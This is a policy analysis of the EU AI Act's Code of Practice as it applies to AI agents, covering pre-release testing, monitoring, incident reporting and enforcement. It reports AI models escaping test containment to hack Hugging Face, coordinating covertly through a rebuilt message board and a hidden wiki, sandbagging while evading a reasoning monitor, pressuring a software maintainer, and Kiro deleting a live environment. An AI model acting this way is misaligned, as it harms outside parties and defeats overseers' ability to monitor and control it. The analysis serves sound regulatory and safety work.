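Testing a model with real tools can cause real harm. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after an incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, in which earlier models behaved in severely misaligned ways. The incident centred on hard problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and OpenAI now runs a version of that benchmark entirely offline. This is sensible, but it makes the test less like customers' agents, most of which are online. Appendix 3.2 calls for equivalent tool access, while Appendix 4.4 calls for isolation of the model. Signatories have to reconcile the two, usually by simulating the outside world.

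Simulations are also less reliable because models increasingly detect them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as reposted by barnoldlaw (2026), lists this as one reason reliable testing before release has become harder. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently in a customer's product.

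OpenAI also instructed Astra to do worse on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide that it was underperforming, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment does not show that Astra deliberately underperforms without being told to, but it does show that a signatory could not count on catching it, which makes the duty to minimise deception hard to fulfil.

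One partial solution is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept the earlier conversation in each fixed, and had Astra produce the next turn in the production harness, with a language model simulating the tools. A judge model, shown pairs of real and simulated records, mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time; guessing at random would give 50%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of these runs, far below Apollo's figures. A laboratory could do something similar with customers' agents if it had their permission and enough records.

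### From test results to a release decision

Signatories compare the results with their capability-based risk tiers. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Anthropic describes a tiered system in the public framework it wrote for California's SB 53. OpenAI's scale includes "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, Astra reached Critical, which noze describes as the top of the scale. If OpenAI used the same scale to comply with the Code, it would now have to add a tier above Critical, though the framework it has given the AI Office may already contain one.

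Before deciding, the signatory must add a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, safeguards that fail, and tests that don't bring out the model's full capabilities. OpenAI's biology tests illustrate the last of these. Astra scored 63.3% on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused to answer many of them. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90.0%. OpenAI applied its High safeguards partly because of such adjusted scores.

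The same reasoning applies to scaffolding. Suppose the laboratory sets a tier at 50% on a set of hacking tasks and its model scores 44% with a basic loop. If better scaffolding raised its previous model's score by 8 points, the laboratory should assume that customers or attackers will get the new model to 52%, and treat the tier as reached. A laboratory that has already tried several good scaffolds can justify a smaller margin. Careful testing under Appendix 3.2 and a wide margin therefore partly substitute for each other, and the testing can be worth the effort because it avoids unnecessary restrictions.

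Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may still release a model that reaches a tier, but only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable after taking safeguards into account. The more the decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly Appendix 3.3 requires the signatory to test it, including against people who try to defeat it. For agents, this should include attacks spread over many steps. OpenAI released Astra to the public after strengthening its safeguards.

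Measure 7.3 then requires the signatory to describe in its Model Report how it elicited the model and how scores compare across versions and settings. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to those of the fully elicited model. The report must include the signatory's assumptions about how others will build the model into systems, such as an assumption that every payment will need approval. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must also state the foreseeable conditions in which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. These could include the spread of agents that pay without approval.

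The AI Office also gets at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample can be a trajectory, the full record of its steps. Five trajectories help an official understand what the test was like, but are unlikely to include a rare failure. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, 34 of the 54,218 runs were flagged as seriously misaligned, so five random samples would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The official would need roughly 4,800 samples for a 95% chance. Measure 7.3 partly compensates for this, because signatories must also provide any trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can request more random samples.

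### What companies publish about their agent tests

Model Reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders must rely on system cards and other public documents. When the Code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that its safety chapter went far beyond industry practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows what eight developers had reported by November 2025, three of whom described their methods.

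| Developer and model | Attempts and computing budget | Scaffolding and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible text limits in cyber tests; five attempts in some virology tests | Context resets and automatic summaries; code editor and terminal |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts in cyber tests | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolding "where relevant", without naming the tests |
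| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 of two hours in machine-learning tests | Agent harnesses in cyber, machine-learning and deception tests |

The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI or the three Chinese developers. For xAI, which has signed the safety chapter, this is a poor sign but not proof of a breach, because the Code does not require signatories to publish every test setting.

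OpenAI's 2026 card is much more specific. Staff ran the most demanding hacking tests in the standard Codex harness, with web access and up to 64 subagents (extra copies that the main agent can put to work). Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some production protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI also compared the same model in Codex and in "dots", its always-on agents with their own computer and browser. The overall rate of severe misalignment was similarly low in both, at 0.84% for dots.

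OpenAI is still vague about its capability tests in general, writing that it used scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" and that the results are a lower bound that other scaffolding might exceed. The two harnesses it compares are also its own products. An independent builder's agent may have neither OpenAI's confirmation policy nor its automatic review of risky commands.

Anthropic also published results in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on safety in coding and computer use, and on attacks against the models in agentic settings. It tested the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on several hacking benchmarks, including ExploitGym. For these models, it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The safety margin should work this way, since unexpected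 behavior in tests is relevant to a model's release.

### Testing a few agents instead of all of them

No provider can test every agent its customers might build. Suppose a customer can choose whether to connect each of five tools, whether to add a memory, one of three approval rules and one of four computing budgets. Those choices allow 768 designs, even before counting differences in prompts. At one day per design, testing would take the provider about two years, which is longer than it would keep the model in service.

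The appendix doesn't require this. A laboratory can choose a few representative designs, vary the features most likely to matter, and state what it has assumed about the rest. For the travel case, it might test a browsing agent with a payment tool, once with approval and once without, then lengthen the task, and then let several copies work together. OpenAI's similar results in Codex and dots suggest that some findings carry over between harnesses.

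The most permissive agent design is the best one to start with when testing for dangerous capabilities. If a model with every tool and a generous budget cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, the same model with fewer tools almost certainly can't either. Testing only that design is not enough to assess a model's tendencies, because they depend on instructions as well as resources. A weaker agent with careless instructions may overstep more often than a powerful agent with good instructions, so the laboratory also needs to test some badly designed agents.

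The approach fails if builders do something the laboratory did not anticipate, but the AI Office can at least see from the stated assumptions which designs the tests left out. If tools or uses change materially after release, the provider may have to reassess the model. The greater weakness is that the provider chooses which designs to test and has a commercial interest in choosing ones that perform well.

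### What outside evaluators need

Appendix 3.5 partly addresses this by requiring qualified, independent evaluators to test the model as well, with two exceptions. A signatory may go without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its release decision. It may also go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and no known difference in affordances may make it materially riskier. New tools could therefore rule out the second exception even when the benchmark scores stay the same.

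Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic made this comparison under its own policy, not the Code. A signatory to the Code would need more than an overall comparison, because a model can be weaker overall and still be better at hacking.

Evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the risk and the method, this can include access to the model's internal calculations, its reasoning and a version with few safeguards. Under Appendix 3 of the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the Code never specifies what "appropriate" access means in practice. They propose three levels: querying the model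 with minimal information about it, partial access to its internals with substantial information, and full access with comprehensive information. They match these respectively to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues consider the lowest level suitable for minor updates, but it looks insufficient for a new frontier model because Appendix 3 requires state-of-the-art elicitation from outside evaluators too.

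In practice, outside evaluators have had little time to test models. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In its November 2025 comparison of outside testing, the Future of Life Institute reported that evaluators had at most two to three weeks with GPT-5 and three to five with Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI said it had given evaluators more than five weeks with Grok 4, but did not name them.

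A year later, Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. An evaluator with ready-made tests may need fewer than 20 business days, but Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and the model was aware of being tested. The UK institute could not complete its agentic tests of whether monitors would catch the model misbehaving.

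Outside evaluators may also need the provider's scaffolding, which Appendix 3.4 does not list among the things they must receive. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra in sandboxes without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own staff gave the model web access and 64 subagents, and it broke into the official release of a hardened browser. The targets also differed, so the setup may not fully explain the different results. But if an evaluator has to test with a weaker agent than the provider's customers can build, reassuring results are weak evidence about those customers' agents. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must describe the access and resources it gave outside evaluators, or have them tell the AI Office directly, so the AI Office can check whether they had a comparable setup.

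## What does the model provider owe once agents are in use?

A provider can test only a few kinds of agent before releasing a model, and customers keep building new ones afterwards. Measure 1.2 of the Code's safety chapter therefore requires signatories to keep assessing a model's systemic risks throughout its life. They must maintain its safeguards, monitor it, update its Model Report when circumstances change, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The reporting duty is the widest because a single death can trigger it, even if the model poses no danger to the EU as a whole.

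### Safeguards for agents

Measure 5.1 requires providers to implement appropriate safeguards, taking into account how they distribute the model. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can tighten a filter on the day it learns of a new attack on AI agents that book travel. A provider that publishes its model's weights can't do this after release, so it has to build more protection into the model beforehand or withhold the most dangerous versions.

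The measure's optional examples include tools for other companies and techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents". For these ecosystems, Samwald and colleagues suggest model identification, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. With model identification, a hotel's website could identify which model is making a booking, and a protocol could limit what one agent can make another do.

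In 2026, some of these techniques are much more developed than others. Communication protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced to connect models to tools, are widely used. But it mainly standardises how models and tools exchange messages, and an agent can send a harmful request in a valid format.

The OECD runs a public database of AI incidents. One entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026), covers a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the model-sharing platform. The entry's summary is AI-generated. Such a database helps providers learn from one another's failures, but they can't use it to detect problems with their customers' agents as they happen.

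Model identification seems the least developed. In the British test discussed below, an agent approached real people under invented identities, and the testers had to tell the platform afterwards what had happened. A label that the agent could omit would not have helped. The laboratory could itself label traffic from a browser it hosts, but if the travel firm runs its own browser, the requests come from the firm's servers.

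Safety techniques that cover groups of agents would be useful, because agents can cooperate in ways nobody planned. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters describes how copies of an unreleased OpenAI model turned an internal tool for distributing code into a shared message board, where they posted working attacks for one another. OpenAI removed the board and fixed the weaknesses behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. A filter that examines one agent at a time would probably miss much of this cooperation.

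### What a provider can see

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring from the model's release until its provider retires it. The signatory gathers information on the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects to judge whether the systemic risks are still acceptable. The measure's eleven example methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, and searches of public forums and known malware. A signatory must take these examples into account but need not use them all.

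The signatory must monitor the model inside its own systems. For other companies' agents, what it can do depends on how those agents access the model.

| What the provider can see | Its own agent | A builder's agent through the API | An agent on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text going in and out of the model | Yes | Usually | No |
| Tool use | Calls and results | Calls the model requests, and results the builder's software sends back | No |
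| The model's hidden reasoning | Yes | Yes, though the builder may not see it | No |
| Whether a person approved an action | Yes | Often not | No |
| What happened afterwards | Often | Only if someone reports it | Only if someone reports it |

If the laboratory sells its own travel-booking agent, it can follow a booking from the first message to the refund request. With the travel firm's agent, it sees up to thirty requests and replies, and perhaps confirmation that a payment went through. It doesn't see the customer later discover that the flight was booked for the wrong month. It may see even less if the firm buys access through a cloud company or if privacy terms limit what the laboratory may keep.

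The developer of an open-weight model sees none of this traffic, but it can still comply with Measure 3.5 by searching software repositories for agents built on its model, reading complaints and working with outside researchers. However, monitoring, as the glossary defines it, ends when the model is no longer available on the market. The developer's duty may therefore end when it takes down its download page, even if thousands of copies are still running.

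Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps. To support monitoring, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its reasoning if available, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one are exempt. The evaluators may publish their findings, and the signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These evaluations could reveal that a model behaves badly with a payment tool, but not how many travel firms have connected one.

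### Seeing is not noticing

Even full access to an agent's records does not guarantee that a provider will spot a problem. In the Hugging Face case, according to Küsters, some of the models' written reasoning seems to have described their actions as illegitimate, but the monitoring system meant to catch this missed it. OpenAI found the activity about two months later, through an outage caused by unusually heavy traffic. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a similar failure. OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a dormant wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts, and outside researchers found them.

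Küsters attributes much of the difficulty to base rates. Suppose an agent product completes 10 million tasks a month, and one task in 100,000 involves serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 99% of those 100 cases and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary tasks will raise about 100,000 alarms, so staff would check about a thousand alarms for each real case they found. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.01%, about one alarm in eleven would be real, which a team could manage.

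Signals from the surrounding computers may be easier to act on. OpenAI's first useful clue came from its infrastructure, and in the British test the warning sign was an unusual data transfer. But for most agents, the builder runs those computers, so the travel firm is better placed than the laboratory to notice that its agent has contacted an unfamiliar server. Recital (e) of the safety chapter says that cooperation with builders is important and mentions agreements to share information, but no measure requires a signatory to make such an agreement with the travel firm.

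### When must the Model Report change?

Measure 7.6's examples of grounds for updating the Model Report include new tools, a material change in how builders integrate the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. None of these requires an update unless the signatory has reason to think that it materially undermines the case for the model's safety. If the signatory assessed its model with a full browser and a payment tool, adding a weather service should not require an update.

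An update involves a full risk assessment, although the signatory may reuse any parts that are still appropriate. When it has to finish depends on where the change came from:

- If the laboratory deliberately changes the model, it must finish before it releases the changed version.
- If the laboratory discovers a change that others made, it should complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it.
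- If the model is among the laboratory's most capable on the market, the AI Office must get an updated report at least every six months anyway, with exceptions, for instance when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

Suppose the laboratory plans to host a payment tool that any customer can switch on. If its safety case assumed that a person would approve every payment, and the tool doesn't require approval, the laboratory has to update the report before launch. Now suppose 400 travel firms build such tools themselves and drop the approval step. The risk may be the same, but the laboratory has not changed its model, so it has to update the report within a reasonable time of finding out, and nobody has defined how long that is. A rule requiring an update before release would not work here because the laboratory does not control when the firms launch.

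Under Measure 4.2, the laboratory may continue to offer the model while it writes the update only if the systemic risks are acceptable. It must act if they aren't, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be. For example, it might limit how many payments an agent can request per hour until the assessment is done. The laboratory must normally send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. It can take up to 15 more if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith, provided it sends an interim report first.

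### Which incidents, and how fast

The EU and China were the only jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for signatories to do so.

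| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

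The time limit for the initial report starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. Indirect involvement counts, and it is enough for the signatory to suspect that involvement is reasonably likely. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its role, and the response. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

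A provider often cannot tell from its own records that an incident involving a customer's agent has occurred. Measure 9.1 therefore requires signatories to check sources such as press and police reports, social media and incident databases. They must also help builders and users report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the signatory or the authorities. For the travel firm, this might mean a reporting address in the laboratory's documentation. The firm could ignore it, because the Code binds only signatories.

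According to Latham & Watkins, builders have their own reporting duty under Article 73 only if they provide a high-risk system. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance covers that duty but not the model provider's. The travel agent is not a high-risk system, so if it contributed to someone's death, perhaps by sending a customer with a severe allergy to the wrong clinic, the firm would not have to report it under Article 73. The laboratory would have to report it under its separate duty, but someone would first have to tell the laboratory what had happened.

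The law is also unclear about how serious an incident must be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). That list does not include cybersecurity breaches, for which the Code sets a five-day deadline. The glossary gives the Act's definition priority where the two conflict, so a signatory might argue that it need not report a breach that leads to none of the listed harms. But the Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches would be pointless if they never counted in their own right.

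Odd behaviour without harm has no obvious deadline at all, as TNW observes about the wiki. OpenAI filed a report on it anyway.

It is unclear whether providers must report incidents that happen during testing. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Commitment 9 of the Code covers incidents along "the entire model lifecycle", which favours reporting, although a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. Article 2(8) also keeps testing in real-world conditions within the Act, but that wording fits a planned trial much better than an accidental escape. Küsters asks the AI Office to clarify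 the point, which seems sensible because developers often run their riskiest tests before release.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost a service for 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Reuters. Gardhouse and Oueslati call this a "13-hour AWS regional outage", which overstates the incident if Amazon's account is right. Amazon writes that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of the 39 regions of AWS, its cloud division, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The Decoder places the region in mainland China.

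Amazon blames user error, saying a misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The *Financial Times* article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that no second person's approval was needed. These accounts are compatible, since the permissions were too broad and the agent used them to do something drastic. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a change made outside the model.

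None of these accounts names the model behind Kiro. Amazon trains its own models and also sells access to other companies' models. If Kiro ran on an Amazon systemic-risk model, Amazon would have had a model provider's duties as well as an agent builder's. If another company had trained the model, that company would have been responsible for any report under Article 55.

If Amazon's account is accurate, nobody had to report the incident. A cloud service can be critical infrastructure, but a 13-hour outage of a spending tool is not an irreversible disruption. An agent that deletes files with valid permissions has not breached security in the usual sense, and losing access to cost reports for half a day is not serious harm to property. Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, downtime can be a malfunction, as Hunton notes, but a malfunction becomes a serious incident only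 if it leads to one of the listed harms. Amazon would not have had to report under Article 73 either, because a general coding agent isn't a high-risk system and the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

If the agent had permanently destroyed the control records of a European power grid, calling the event user error would not have settled whether the model provider had to report it. The engineer's permissions would still have been a cause, but so would the model's decision to delete, and indirect involvement is enough under Measure 9.3. The provider would have had two days to report after learning of the event, whether it learned in December or from the press on 20 February 2026. If it learned in February, the deadline would have been 22 February, some two months after the damage.

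The outage may still count as a near miss, which the glossary defines as a situation where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". An agent that behaved the same way with the same permissions could have deleted something far more important. This is a fairly broad reading, because almost any careless deletion would qualify under it.

### A near miss in a British test

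The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s test of July 2026 fits the definition better. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and pressured a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

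The institute writes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. If the project had accepted the code and other software had then used it, a serious cybersecurity breach could easily have followed. Because the attempt failed, "near miss" seems a more accurate label than "breach".

There are reasons for caution. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They had not told the agents to stay off the internet, and some runs contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The institute also could not yet say how far the model believed the scenario was fictional, because its early analysis was mixed.

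Anthropic could point out that nobody can buy the model in the configuration the institute tested. The event still falls within the chapter, because in risk assessment "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards. The argument is stronger at the next step, which is deciding whether the event undermined the case for the version that customers use. If that case relied on filters, a test without them provides little evidence against it. If it relied on the model's own tendency not to deceive people, the test is evidence against it, though weaker evidence if the model treated the people in the test as fictional. Anthropic's Model Report would show what the case relied on, but only the AI Office is entitled to the full version.

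Signatories must consider a near miss when they identify risks, and may have to update the Model Report or their wider safety framework because of it. They do not have to report a near miss by itself, but if it is plausibly connected to a later incident, the report on that incident should include data on it. Since Measure 7.6 covers near misses involving similar models, other signatories with comparable models should check whether their safety cases still hold, even though their models were not part of the test.

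## Who enforces these duties, and what has been done so far?

The AI Office enforces model providers' duties, while national authorities supervise most of the agents that other companies build. The AI Office has had formal powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent dozens of requests for information, but it does not appear to have fined any provider or ordered one to change a model.

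### What the AI Office can do

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can request information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million. The maximum is €15 million for any provider with a turnover of €500 million or less, so a fine could exceed a small developer's annual turnover.

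A provider also risks a fine if it ignores a request, gives inaccurate information or refuses access to its model. These fines matter for agents because the provider holds most of the evidence on how its model behaves with tools.

Withdrawing a model would affect every agent that runs on it. The travel firm would lose its product immediately, even if it had followed every rule. In all but the worst cases, the AI Office will probably first require the provider to reduce the particular risk, for instance with a better filter against hidden instructions. That would leave the firm in business.

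Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a builder whose agent runs on one of these models may have to wait before the AI Office can act on missing documentation.

The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. It held these for a year before August 2026, and it uses its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. Dialogue is quicker than formal action and probably gets more out of a cooperative company. But the dialogues are not public, so builders cannot find out whether the AI Office has already raised a weakness in the model they use.

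An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets procedures for how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Further rules were still in draft in October. They would let each of six kinds of investigative step restart a five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

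### Who supervises an agent?

Under Article 75, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office is responsible for an AI system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

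The rule on systems and models from the same provider has exceptions. The Commission's original proposal left systems related to Annex I products, such as medical devices, with national authorities. The Council, which represents the member states, pressed for more exceptions for law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. National authorities may therefore supervise an agent in one of these areas even if the same provider built both the agent and its model.

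| Agent | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The travel firm's agent on the laboratory's model | AI Office | National authority |
| The laboratory's own travel agent | AI Office | AI Office |
| The travel firm's agent, built into a designated booking platform | AI Office | AI Office |
| An agent that an EU agency uses to book staff travel | AI Office | European Data Protection Supervisor |

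A builder that retrains a model heavily enough to become its provider would presumably also come under the AI Office's supervision, because it would then provide both the modified model and the agent.

Suppose the travel firm sells its agent in Portugal. Neither authority could do much about the ticket for the wrong month, because no duty under the Act covers that mistake. But suppose a customer chatting with the agent about a refund asks whether it is a real person, and the agent says yes. A Portuguese authority could investigate whether the firm designed its agent to tell people they are dealing with an AI, as Article 50 requires. The AI Office could investigate whether the laboratory knew that its model tends to deny being an AI and left this out of the information it owes builders under Article 53.

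Each authority would need evidence that the other could get more easily. The firm has the prompts and chat records, and the laboratory has the test results. The Portuguese authority could ask for details of the model through the AI Office, but it could not order the laboratory to retrain the model. If the laboratory also sold the agent, the AI Office would handle both questions.

In August, the AI Office opened a confidential channel where builders can report suspected infringements by model providers, so the firm does not have to wait for either authority. This gives a small firm some leverage over a laboratory that won't answer its questions, though a complaint may take far longer than switching to another model.

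National authorities may be slower to act because many countries are behind schedule. Member states had to notify the Commission of a single point of contact for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament think tank briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). More may have done so since.

### Who has signed the Code?

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first signatories in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They are Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24. The Commission doesn't explain the lower number on its page,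 but notes there that some signatories may not appear immediately. The large companies that Euronews named in 2025 are all still on the list.

xAI has signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it. According to Euronews, it complained that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking "the wrong path" on AI. TechInformed also noted in 2025 that no Chinese company had signed, and the 2026 list still has none of the well-known Chinese developers. They do not seem to have given public reasons, so it is better to say that they haven't signed than that they refused.

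Companies that have not signed the Code must show by other means that they comply, and they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that this is because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. The AI Office promised not to fault signatories during the first year if they had not yet implemented every commitment, but this leniency ended in August 2026.

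Companies that signed the Code have still been questioned. The press has named two laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, as recipients of safety requests, and both have signed the whole Code.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before its enforcement powers began. Reuters reported on 31 July that the talks concerned recent hacking incidents involving the companies' models (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

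The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

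Much of this first round had little to do with agents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these questions covered:

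- how the companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The last question is the most relevant to the travel firm, since a laboratory's answer should show how much it knows about its customers' agents. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that the Commission sent some providers no request because it had already been in close contact with them.

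In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the Hugging Face break-in, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin adds that The Next Web had not independently verified the report, and that Virkkunen named no companies in her speech on the subject.

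These may be the same requests that went out in August, because the topics Virkkunen listed in October (security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use) closely match the earlier ones. On 9 October she added that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question concerns agents, since a model would need tools to break out.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models in the break-in was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the market, the exemption is a weaker defence for that model. The AI Office can ask about security whether or not the exemption covers these incidents. Article 55 requires providers to protect every systemic-risk model on the market, and an escape during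 testing is a good reason to ask how well they do it.

No public request, investigation or decision under the Act seems to concern an agent that one company built on another company's model. The agents in the two reported cases belonged to the laboratories and were not products that customers were using. The Commission also doesn't appear to have used its power to evaluate a model, though it said earlier in 2026 that, once its powers began, it would secure access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos if needed (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

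The Commission has also taken steps on AI under the Digital Services Act, which are easy to confuse with enforcement of the AI Act. For example, it designated ChatGPT as a search engine and began investigating X in January 2026. The investigation concerns sexually explicit images linked to X's Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

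Requests for information are a modest start, but four months is a short time for a new regulator. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work. More may therefore be under way than the public knows.

### Can the authorities keep up with agents?

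Gardhouse and colleagues doubt it, partly because authority is divided. An agent's failure may come from the model, a tool, the setting or some combination of these, and different companies hold the relevant records. An authority may have to establish the cause before it knows whether it has jurisdiction. Even where the AI Office is in charge, it needs national authorities for coercive measures on their territory. The researchers also point out that citizens have no right to sue under the Act, so supervision falls almost entirely on these public bodies.

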